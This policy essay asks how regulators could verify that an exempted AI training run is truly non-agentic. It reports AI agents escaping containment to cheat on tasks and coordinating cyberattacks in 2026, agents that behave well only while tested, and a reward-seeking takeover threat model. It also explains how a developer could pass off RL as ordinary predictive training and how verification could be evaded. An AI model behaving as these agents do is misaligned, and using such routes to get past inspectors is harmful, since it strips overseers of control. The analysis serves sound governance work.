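# Verifying that exempted AI is non-agentic: how a regulator could check training and deployment

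## What the exemption would permit and what has to be proved

An exemption for non-agentic AI is a proposed exception to limits on AI development. Several researchers want governments to restrict AI agents, meaning systems that choose actions for the outcomes they expect them to bring about. Some of these researchers would still allow very large systems that only predict and explain. A predictor estimates what is true or likely, and its developer has not trained it to bring anything about. The exemption would let a developer carry out an exempt run, meaning a training run far above the general limit, by declaring that the product will be a predictor.

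A developer's declaration that its system is non-agentic is hard to verify. Developers use the same chips and data centres for agentic and non-agentic systems, and further training or some ordinary software may turn a finished predictor into an agent. A regulator or treaty body would therefore need evidence of how the model was trained and what people did with it afterwards.

### How developers make a large model

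A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text split into word fragments, called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds trillions of tokens through the model, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. This is a predictive objective, meaning that it rewards the model only for assigning high probability to data that was fixed in advance and that the model's outputs do not affect.

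Any training after pretraining is called post-training, and much of it today is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts, a person or program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in September 2026, describes three uses of RL. Companies reward private reasoning that ends in an answer that can be checked and is correct, the completion of tasks with software tools or with other people, and behaviour that human raters (or models trained to predict those raters) approve of. In each case the score depends on what the output achieved. Pretraining has no such scoring step, and the exemption relies on that difference.

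A model by itself only turns text into text. To get it to act, engineers add scaffolding, ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly.

Regulators measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate of the total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) applies this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

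The example from here on is a hypothetical exempt training run of 10^26 FLOP. The model has 300 billion active parameters, the weights used to process any one token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the run processes about 56 trillion tokens. The developer uses 20,000 H100-equivalents, each able to perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the theoretical peak of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Real runs never reach that peak. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run lasts about 146 days and uses 70 million chip-hours.

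### Why the limits would fall on agents

The best-known case for singling out agents is *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*. Cohen and colleagues worry about systems that plan over long horizons much better than people do. Such a system, if its goal is to maximise its reward, has an incentive to remove anyone who can withhold that reward.

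Michael Cohen, the lead author, listed the conditions in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and act rationally under uncertainty. It must be unable to rule out that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward, and it must not lose too much by experimenting with that channel. A takeover must also be possible. If these conditions hold, Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to take control of the channel and keep using resources to protect it, because the risk of interruption never falls to zero.

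*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post on the *Science* article, objects that this misdescribes reinforcement learning. In psychology, a reward raises the probability of the response that preceded it, and the animal or machine need not value the reward. The objection counts against the claim that an agent wants its reward signal, but much less against Bengio's version, in which "seeking" is shorthand: a system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded, whether or not it has anything resembling a desire. A rule about agents needs only this weaker claim. The incidents Bengio sets out to explain, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated cyberattacks during 2026, also support it, though they fall well short of establishing the takeover argument.

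Cohen and his co-authors want the law to apply before anyone builds the agent, because they do not trust tests on the finished product. An agent that can recognise a test has reason to behave well until the test is over. If this argument is right, regulators would learn nothing about the first system that can recognise a test from years of good results on systems that cannot.

A predictor is meant to keep much of the benefit without the incentive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI, in which one component generates theories to explain data and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They foresee that it could speed up scientific work, help researchers build more capable systems safely, and serve as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm. In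 an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent might propose installing a patch, and the Predictor would forecast the consequences.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define the idea more exactly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Asked about a statement y in a context x, the system returns a number Q(y | x) that approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from updating a prior belief on all the data. The answer depends on the prior, the data and the class of models, not on what the answer would cause. To ensure this, they require consequence-invariant training, which never favours a model for the effects its outputs have, or would have, once deployed. They put any agency a user needs into scaffolding that auditors can read.

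Nobody has yet shown such a system working. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper lists requirements for a central step, converting raw text into labelled claims and observations, but gives no algorithm for it. The closest thing to an exempt product today is an ordinary language model that has had no training beyond pretraining.

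Even people who favour predictors have not settled whether that should count. In the interview, Cohen says he would "give a pass" to pure imitators of humans, arguing that a perfect imitator, however much computation goes on inside it, produces only what a human might have produced. Bengio and his colleagues worry that a model trained to continue human writing also picks up human drives, including self-preservation. Cohen co-wrote both Scientist AI papers, so these are not really opposing camps, but anyone drafting an exemption has to choose between the two views. Today's chatbots would probably not qualify under either view. Cohen counts any model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback as a reinforcement learner, though a weak one.

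### The rules that could contain an exemption

No law or treaty in force appears to contain an exemption of this kind, and the regimes that could include one are still proposals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. As Osogami describes it, passing that threshold brings duties such as technical documentation, so there is no ban from which a predictor could be exempted. In the United States, President Trump repealed the 2023 executive order that had relied on training compute. Internationally, there are still only appeals for regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, reported that Bengio called in September for governments to license the most advanced systems and require liability insurance.

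In the *Science* proposal, Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and would put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to favor those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities, because nobody can safely test for them. Osogami notes that the article gives no figure for "enough". Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that compute is a crude measure and that the right number might lie anywhere from 10^20-something to 10^30-something FLOP. He also expected the rule to catch some harmless systems. He suggested export controls for other countries, or treaties with steps to verify compliance.

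Osogami objects that measuring training compute misses agents whose abilities come from computation during use, such as searching through many possible plans. He would limit how many steps a system may take on its own, however it was trained. An exemption based on training alone has the same gap, because a lawfully trained predictor can be used inside a search program.

The second proposal, a full draft treaty, is much more detailed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training by scale. The thresholds look small compared with the example run.

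| Threshold in the MIRI draft | What happens above it | Time the example run's cluster would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | The coalition must approve the run and may monitor it | 21 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training only | Ban | 3.5 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP, any training | Ban | 35 hours |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer gives the coalition's technical body an estimate of the run's FLOP and supervised access to the code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and each must approve the run in writing. The technical body may ask for checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through) and may halt the run if it sees worrying behaviour.

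The draft also lets the technical body grant carve-outs that may exceed even the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, plus other activities that the body's Director-General deems safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The article on training does not mention non-agentic AI, so a predictor would have to qualify under the clause on other safe activities. The approved list would be a natural place to specify the permitted training method.

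The example run would fit poorly among the drafters' examples, which are applications with a narrow purpose, because it would use a hundred times the permitted compute to produce a general system. The drafters also want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a very capable predictor with the wrong software around it might meet that definition. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that broad limits forgo the benefits of AI, which is why most proposals plan for the limits to end. The pressure for an exemption comes from wanting some of those benefits earlier.

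An exemption would also make verification harder. Under a flat cap, inspectors can mostly just check whether a run is too big. With an exemption, one run can be lawful and another of the same size unlawful, so inspectors would have to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity. Aaron Scher has acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this is difficult.

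### What an inspector would have to confirm

For the example run to deserve its exemption, five separate claims have to be true.

1. The developer, or the state, has declared every large run. Perfect records for the example run are worth little if a second cluster is training an agent.
2. This run used the declared method. The 146 days went into the predictive objective, with no reinforcement learning mixed in.
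3. The finished model is what the record says it is. The weights that inspectors test came out of the run they examined, and nobody swapped the file.
4. Nobody has retrained the model. Post-training at MIRI's 10^23 limit would add only a thousandth to the compute of the example run.
5. Nobody runs the model as an agent. Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that their guarantees do not preclude the use of the Predictor within an agentic system, and they leave deliberate human misuse out of scope.

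Proving one of these does little to prove the rest. Inspectors could watch the entire example run and still know nothing about a copy of the weights in another country. Cohen himself thinks it plausible that someone could retrain an imitator toward a different objective and bring out abilities it didn't show while imitating, although he is unsure how easy that would be.

How much proof is enough depends on who might be cheating. A regulator can demand a licensed company's logs, enter its buildings, question its engineers under penalty and take away its licence, and the company has a business to lose. A state determined to cheat controls the police, the electricity grid and the secrecy laws. It can order a company to falsify records, punish an engineer who talks, and pay for a second data centre that makes no commercial sense. A logging requirement that keeps a licensed company honest may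 therefore give almost no assurance against a government that can rewrite the logs. Scher and colleagues assume that China and the United States will each suspect the other of hiding chips, so they add short-notice inspections, protection for whistleblowers and each side's own intelligence work.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest developer or pass a dishonest one. Suppose they examine 100 exempt runs, two of them fraudulent, using a check that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. It will flag about seven runs, and about five of those will be honest. A domestic regulator can tolerate that, since a flag leads to an audit and some delay. Between states, the same error rate is far more dangerous. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an accused party has five days to answer an inquiry, and the possible responses to a violation range from extra monitoring to sanctions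 and, as a last resort, targeted military action. Loosening the check to reduce false alarms would let more frauds through, and if the takeover argument is right, the consequences of even one could be irreversible.

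## Writing a definition that an inspector can check

Inspectors can confirm that the example run used the declared method only if the law defines that method by features they can check. The word "non-agentic" does not name such a feature, because inspectors cannot tell whether a model is an agent by examining its weights. Drafters have four main options. They could ban a kind of training algorithm, most simply with the words "no reinforcement learning". They could restrict the sources of training data. They could require consequence-invariant training, the condition LawZero sets for its own predictor. Or they could regulate what the deployed system does instead of how it was trained, as Osogami proposes. Each option requires different evidence, and each would exempt some agents or exclude some predictors.

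### Banning reinforcement learning

A developer can carry out RL with a purely predictive loss function (the quantity that the program adjusts the weights to reduce). A ban on RL is therefore harder to enforce than it looks, even if inspectors read the training code, find the loss function and check the logs for rollouts.

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x, and let ∇ log p(y | x) be the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. In predictive training, the developer reduces the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(y* | x) over a dataset of reference answers y*. In RL the model writes its own answers, and each answer y earns a reward r(x, y). *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the two gradients side by side. Each step moves the weights along one of these averages:

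- Predictive training: the average, over the dataset, of ∇ log p(y* | x)
- RL (the "policy gradient"): the average, over the model's own answers, of r(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Predictive training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL) both make particular answers more probable. In RL, the model generates the answers, and the reward multiplies each update. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats predictive training on chosen examples as a special case of the policy gradient, in which the dataset is fixed and the multiplier is 1.

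Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths question, and a checking program gives the third and seventh a reward of 1 and the others 0. Let g₃ and g₇ be the gradients of the two correct answers. The RL update is (g₃ + g₇)/8, since the other six terms are multiplied by zero. Suppose the developer instead saves the two correct answers to a file, deletes the rest and takes an ordinary predictive step on the file. That update is (g₃ + g₇)/2. The RL update is a quarter of the predictive one, so a developer who cuts the predictive step size to a quarter gets the same weights as with RL. For a batch of many questions, the factor is the share of answers kept. An inspector who reads the second program will find a cross-entropy loss and a data file, but no reward.

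Researchers use this equivalence openly. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), dropping the failed samples leaves a cross-entropy loss, and STaR, ReST and ReST-EM follow this pattern. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) describes training a model on its own answers, filtered for correctness, as an implicit form of RL.

The match is exact only for the first training step. After that, the saved answers come from an earlier version of the model. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) classes any further steps on those answers as supervised learning that aims to imitate the old model's successes. To keep following the policy gradient, the developer has to generate new answers after every step. But a developer who repeatedly generates answers, filters them and trains on those that pass gets much the same effect in coarser steps.

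Most RL also makes wrong answers less likely, and a developer can rewrite this part of training as prediction too. If the developer subtracts the average reward of 0.25, each correct answer counts for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Inspectors could look for negative counts, since no ordinary dataset contains them, but a developer can avoid using them. *NFT* (2025) shows how to learn from both right and wrong answers by maximum likelihood, the predictive criterion, using an implicit model of the wrong ones.

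A drafter could define RL more broadly, as any training in which someone scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This definition would cover training on filtered data, but an inspector could no longer identify RL from the loss function alone, because the code does not record who wrote each example or why the developer kept it.

### Goal-directed behaviour from a predictive objective

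The broader definition still misses a design that needs neither rollouts nor scores on the model's own outputs. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained systems to play video games and control simulated robots by predicting recorded actions. They rewrote each log of earlier play as a repeating sequence of three items: the return-to-go (the total reward still to come in that recording), the state of the game, and the action taken. They then trained a GPT-style model to predict the action, using cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones.

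To use the finished model, an operator enters a high return-to-go and the current state. The model predicts the action that would accompany that return. Software carries out the action, subtracts the reward obtained from the target, and queries the model again.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with the shortest path through a network of points. They trained a model only on random walks, with a reward of −1 for each step away from the destination. They introduced the aim of finding a short route only after training, by asking the model for the highest possible return, and it produced optimal routes.

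Decision Transformer's results on standard tests were good but uneven. On the Atari game Breakout, it scored 267.5 after training on 1% of an archive of recorded play, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The same network scored 138.9 without the return-to-go, and CQL, a leading RL method for recorded data, scored 211.1. On Qbert, however, Decision Transformer scored only 15.4, compared with CQL's 104.2. Where data was plentiful, imitating only the best-scoring slice of the recordings often worked about as well as Decision Transformer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names "trajectory stitching" as the central limitation, which is the difficulty of joining good stretches from different recordings. Work on the approach continues, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes successors that condition on demonstrations or future states instead of returns.

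These tasks are small, and they do not show that a model the size of the example run would plan well if trained this way. But the legal difficulty does not depend on size. Training of this kind fits the definition of a predictive objective exactly, yet it produces a system that selects actions by the outcomes associated with them. Forbidding outcome labels in the data would be impractical because ordinary text is full of them, from chess games printed with their results to forum posts with vote counts.

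### Restricting where the data comes from

A data-origin rule might require that all training data existed before the run began, and that no AI agent or version of the model wrote any of it. The evidence would be an inventory of sources, a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, deposited with the regulator before the run, and spot checks. This rule would catch the two saved answers in the example above, which the ban on RL algorithms allows.

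Spot checks are only good at finding large violations. Suppose inspectors draw 10,000 passages of equal length at random from the example run's 56 trillion tokens and recognise every agent transcript they see. If transcripts make up one part in a thousand, or 56 billion tokens, the sample will contain about ten. If they make up one part in a million, which is still 56 million tokens, the sample has a 99% chance of containing none.

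The rule would also exclude genuine predictors. Text collected from the web now includes a lot of chatbot output, so a strict rule could disqualify almost any recent corpus. It would also disqualify LawZero's design. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues plan to train the question-answering component on synthetic examples generated by the system's own world model, and say that in principle it could learn from these alone. They compare the benefit to that of AlphaGo, which surpassed human Go players by learning from games it generated itself. Yet a Decision Transformer trained on random walks, or on recordings of human players, would fully satisfy the rule.

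### Turning consequence-invariance into a checklist

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A predictor whose forecasts influence people could similarly make its own forecasts come true, and consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for doing so.

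Requirement 3.36 of Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper states the condition, which covers the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing among checkpoints. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training may correct it for a wrong forecast but not for causing an outcome that somebody dislikes.

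Section 5.1 of the paper gives a mathematical version. Let σ be a shuffle that exchanges possible futures which the prior treats as equally likely and leaves the past unchanged. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question. The objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such shuffle. The training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ₁ to σQ₂ is always as likely as a step from Q₁ to Q₂. If training favoured predictors that bring about one future over an equally likely alternative, exchanging the two futures would change the score, so J(Q) would not equal J(σQ).

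The paper's example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that the published forecast can shift. Swapping up and down is a permitted shuffle. A predictor with the invariance property therefore cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. The property excludes much steering but not all of it, because the predictor could still steer the number to zero, which the swap doesn't change.

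An inspector cannot test for any of this by questioning the model. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal requirement (5.4) is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior" and may need relaxing, and they leave its exact relation to Requirement 3.36 for future work. The argument that such training rarely produces a dangerous predictor belongs with tests of the finished model. Inspectors can examine the code and the records, and the paper's conditions translate into four checks.

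1. **The dataset is fixed in advance.** The developer deposits a fingerprint of the data before the run, and inspectors confirm that the run read nothing else. Observations made after deployment may enter only a larger dataset for a later run.
2. **Nothing comes back from deployment.** Inspectors trace every input to the loss function and confirm that no user ratings, sales figures or task results reach it.
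3. **The developer chooses checkpoints only on fixed data.** The developer writes down the selection rule beforehand and keeps every candidate, so that inspectors can repeat the choice.
4. **The model keeps no memory between queries.** Its answer depends only on the current question and the context supplied with it. Inspectors read the code that serves the model and repeat questions in different orders.

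Inspectors could also look for a particular structure in the objective. The paper suggests using one loss to train the model's explanations of past data and another to train its forecasts of consequences, with a "stop-gradient" instruction between them that keeps errors in the forecasts from altering the explanations. The authors have not yet shown that this arrangement satisfies the formal requirement.

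All four checks have gaps. The first covers only a single run, but companies train models in series. A company could retrain every month and keep whichever design its customers preferred, which would select for consequences between runs even if each run passed the check. A manager who had seen the results of a private trial could pick a checkpoint and justify the choice afterwards with fixed data. Scaffolding can supply memory by pasting earlier exchanges into the next question, and the paper's own framework lets the context include a history of past queries.

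Decision Transformer also passes the checklist. Its dataset is fixed, no data from deployment feeds back into training, the developer can select checkpoints by prediction error, and each query includes its own history. LawZero's full design is stricter, since it also requires data that separates facts from what people have said, and a target that equals the Bayesian posterior. But a statute that copied only Requirement 3.36 would exempt Decision Transformer.

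### A predictor that learns from its own samples

One clear advantage of consequence-invariance over a ban on RL concerns how a predictor learns to reason. LawZero's design includes an Explainer, a trained component that proposes statements relevant to a question, somewhat as a scientist proposes possible causes. The Predictor then estimates how likely those statements are and uses them to refine its answer. It also learns from them during training.

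Bengio and colleagues do not specify how to train the Explainer. They compare its output to chains of thought, the written reasoning that language models produce before an answer. Their cited examples include STaR, one of the filtering methods that amount to RL. They also cite a method that Bengio helped develop, described in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which trains a language model to find lines of reasoning Z that connect a question X to a known answer Y. The model writes candidate reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the original language model assigns to the whole text XZY. Training continues until the model produces each Z with a probability proportional to its reward. The algorithm is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Hu and colleagues describe as "diversity-seeking reinforcement learning".

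A blanket ban on RL or on self-generated data would therefore forbid the most obvious way to train an honest predictor to reason. Requirement 3.36 allows this method, provided that every reward comes from the fixed dataset and a fixed model, because the rewards then don't depend on any effect on the outside world. The first check must therefore require the observations to be fixed in advance but allow the model to generate its own hypotheses about them.

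Companies also train reasoning models by rewarding any chain of thought that ends in the right answer to a maths problem. Read literally, Requirement 3.36 permits this too, because the question and answer are fixed and nothing depends on deployment. But this is one of the uses of RL that Bengio blames for producing misbehaving agents.

Ordinary RL trains a model to maximise reward, whereas a GFlowNet trains it to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. When Hu and colleagues wanted a model to produce random whole numbers up to 100, PPO, a common reward-maximising method, left the model's original bias towards certain numbers in place, because every valid number earned the same reward. With their GFlowNet method, the divergence from an even spread fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that this approach is safer because the model gives weight to every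 plausible explanation instead of settling on one.

But the same paper notes that changing one setting, the "temperature", can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser. Suppose one line of reasoning earns twice the reward of another. A GFlowNet trained on the plain reward chooses it twice as often. If the developer changes the temperature so that rewards are raised to the tenth power, the GFlowNet chooses it 1,024 times as often, which is effectively maximisation. A usable rule would therefore have to specify both the permitted objective and its permitted temperature.

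*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasoning component, which generates ideas, need not meet the same safety standard as the component that estimates probabilities, because the estimator checks its work. That may be sound engineering, but an exempt product could then contain a part that would not qualify by itself, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody ran that part alone.

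### Hard cases

The table applies the three training rules to methods a developer might want to use in an exempt run. "Ban on RL" here means the narrow version, which inspectors enforce by reading the algorithm and its loss function.

| Training method | Ban on RL | Data-origin rule | Consequence-invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL from human feedback | Fails | Fails, since the model writes the answers | Fails, since the reward is the rater's reaction |
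| Preference optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons | Passes | Fails if a model wrote the answers, as is usual | Should fail, but the wording leaves room for argument |
| Filtered self-generated data | Passes | Fails | Depends on the filter: an answer key passes, effects on users fail |
| Imitation of agents' transcripts | Passes | Fails | Passes on a literal reading |
| GFlowNet training of a reasoning component | Fails | Fails | Passes if all rewards come from fixed data and a fixed model |
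| Decision Transformer | Passes | Passes with human or random play, fails with an agent's recordings | Passes |

The usual form of human-feedback training and preference optimisation both teach a model to produce what raters liked, so a law that banned one and exempted the other would be hard to defend. In the usual form, the developer fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then runs RL against it. Preference optimisation fits the language model directly to the same choices by maximum likelihood. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that going through a reward model can only lose information about the choices. They found that the two-stage method nevertheless works better, most plausibly because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The data on people's choices is itself harmless, and an honest predictor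 could learn from it to forecast which answer people will prefer. The rule should forbid using that data to shape the model's own answers.

Agent transcripts are the most troubling case, because training on them is ordinary prediction of fixed text, but the text records a system pursuing goals. Cohen's argument for exempting imitators does not cover them, since it relies on a perfect imitator producing only what a human might have produced. LawZero would relabel each transcript as a record of what some agent did, so that the model would treat it as evidence about agents and not as a pattern to continue. Until that works, a statute needs a separate clause against agent transcripts, especially because a developer can easily add them after the main training run.

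### Regulating what the deployed system does

A rule about deployment treats every row of the table the same because it ignores training. Osogami proposes that developers or deployers file a list of the actions a system may take by itself, the longest sequence of actions it may take before a human intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit would rise to T actions once experience provides enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible outside effects, such as requests to other software or dealings with people, and not individual tokens or internal reasoning.

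The natural limit for a predictor is a single action, returning a probability, after which it does nothing until the next question. Inspectors would check compliance by comparing the activity logs with the list of permitted actions. The rule would catch a Decision Transformer running in a loop. It would also catch a lawfully trained predictor used inside a search program, which no rule about training can do.

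How much a limit on the number of actions catches depends on what counts as an action. If a model writes a 5,000-line program and a user runs it, the model has acted once, but the program may go on to act thousands of times. The limit would also allow a chatbot that learned from human feedback to flatter and steer its users, as long as it replies once per message. Yet it could exclude a predictor that makes a thousand database lookups to answer one question. Bengio and colleagues would allow such lookups if they serve only to reduce the error on the current question.

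Enforcement is the weaker part of the proposal. One suggestion is to have the agent count its own actions and shut down at the limit, but this would not reassure anyone who already distrusts the agent or its owner. Osogami acknowledges having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and relies on legal penalties to deter deliberate evasion of the limits. A regulator also has to decide on the example run before its 146 days of computation begin, when there is no deployed system to examine. By the time a violation appears in the logs, the weights exist and someone may have copied them.

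### Whether the line is sharp enough for a law

A more basic objection is that predicting and acting are the same computation put to different uses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes ordinary language modelling as a decision process in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. On that description, every language model already acts, and only the software around it determines whether the action is a word on a screen or a bank transfer. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues at LawZero warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and having software carry out the answers.

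LawZero replies that agency comes in degrees and has three parts, which Fornasiere and colleagues call affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A system is more agentic the more it has of all three, and removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. Scientist AI is supposed to have high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

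This reply is fairly strong as an argument about safety. When a user puts a predictor in a loop, the goal is in the user's instructions and software, where an auditor can read it and an operator can delete it. A goal instilled by RL is somewhere in the weights, and currently nobody can reliably find it there. The two systems might behave alike for a while, but only the RL-trained system's purpose could be hidden from the people running it.

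The reply is less useful to someone drafting a statute, who needs a yes or no answer. Inspectors can list a system's affordances, but they have no unit for measuring goal-directedness. In LawZero's own illustration, Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the standard way has no goal, while one that artificially gives double weight to one category has a preference. Yet developers weight their data all the time, repeating good reference works and discarding spam. Keeping the two correct answers out of eight is also a weighting, with one for the correct answers and zero for the rest. The difference between careful editing and RL is the reason for the weights, which is far harder for inspectors to check than a written rule.

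It is more practical to define an exempt training run by a list of permitted methods and their settings. A technical body would use consequence-invariance as the principle for deciding what to add. The list would cover only how the weights are made, so the exemption would also need conditions on use that bind whoever holds the model.

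## Declaring the run and accounting for its computing power

Inspectors can hold a developer to a list of permitted methods only if the developer names its method before training starts. A treaty draft on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book about superintelligence, shows how approval might work for the same band of monitored runs that the MIRI draft covers. A run could go ahead if the treaty's agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency would also approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report each change when making it.

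An exempt run needs a fuller filing, and the regulator's silence should not count as approval, because whether the run is legal depends on how the developer trains the model as well as on its size.

| Item | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 300 billion active parameters, the total number of parameters, and the layout of the layers |
| Objective | Cross-entropy on the declared data, with settings from the permitted list |
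| Code | Everything that loads data, updates weights or saves checkpoints |
| Data | A cryptographic commitment to about 56 trillion tokens in a fixed order, and an inventory of sources |
| Computing power | 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Chips | 20,000 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers and locations |
| Schedule | 146 days at 40% utilisation, with the times of planned checkpoints |
| Permitted changes | For example, lowering the learning rate, skipping a corrupted batch or replacing a broken chip |
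| Other work on the same chips | Tests of the model, with the number of tokens each will use |

Developers already publish much of this. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the layer counts, active parameters (42 billion in the larger model) and training tokens (30 trillion) of its latest models. The report also shows why the filing has to cover each phase separately. After pretraining, Xiaomi ran a "mid-training" phase with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and a new mixture of data, which included transcripts of agents at work. A FLOP total would not distinguish that phase from more pretraining.

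The developer commits to its dataset without revealing it. It cuts the data into blocks, say 56 million blocks of a million tokens each, and puts each block through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes completely if a single character changes. It then hashes the strings together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one 32-byte string remains, and deposits that string with the regulator. Later an inspector can ask for any block. The developer provides it along with 26 intermediate strings, and the inspector checks that they combine to give the deposited string, which they would not if the developer had changed the block after the deposit.

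This proves that the developer fixed the data in advance, but not what the data contains. Even an honest inventory of the data can mislead. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, but it reports in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

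### What existing law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a filing of this kind. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Anyone planning the example run would know from the budget that it would pass this threshold, so the notice would be due around the start of training. The notice only has to show that the threshold applies. Separate technical documentation must cover the training methods, the computing power and energy used, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. The developer describes this objective in prose and gives the document to the EU's AI Office on request. Either "users' approval" or "prediction of the next token" would be a lawful answer.

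The Commission's 2025 guidelines also accept estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for deciding who has passed a threshold, but for the example run it would amount to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the limit at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The example run uses exactly 10^26 operations, so any further training would take it over the threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. The law does not require developers to announce a run before starting it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and,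 after amendments, follows the Californian law closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

California's statute mentions reinforcement learning only to count its computing operations toward the total. None of the three laws requires a developer to commit to an objective before a training run or prove afterwards that it kept to it.

### Counting the operations

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more FLOP per active parameter. The usual rule for predictive training is therefore 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

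RL also uses computing power to generate the text the model trains on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token in a rollout, and another 2 if a frozen reference copy of the model also processes it. Training on the token then takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter. For the example model, a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP to generate and 1.8 × 10^16 to train on, which is only a third more in total than predictive training on the same amount of text.

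Scoring the rollouts takes extra computing power when another model does it, and developers discard some rollouts without training on them. Xiaomi, for instance, generates 16 attempts at each task and drops the whole group if all of them succeed or all fail. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, separates the computing power used for rollouts, weight updates and feedback, and recommends that papers on RL report this split along with the total. A regulator could require developers to report the same split.

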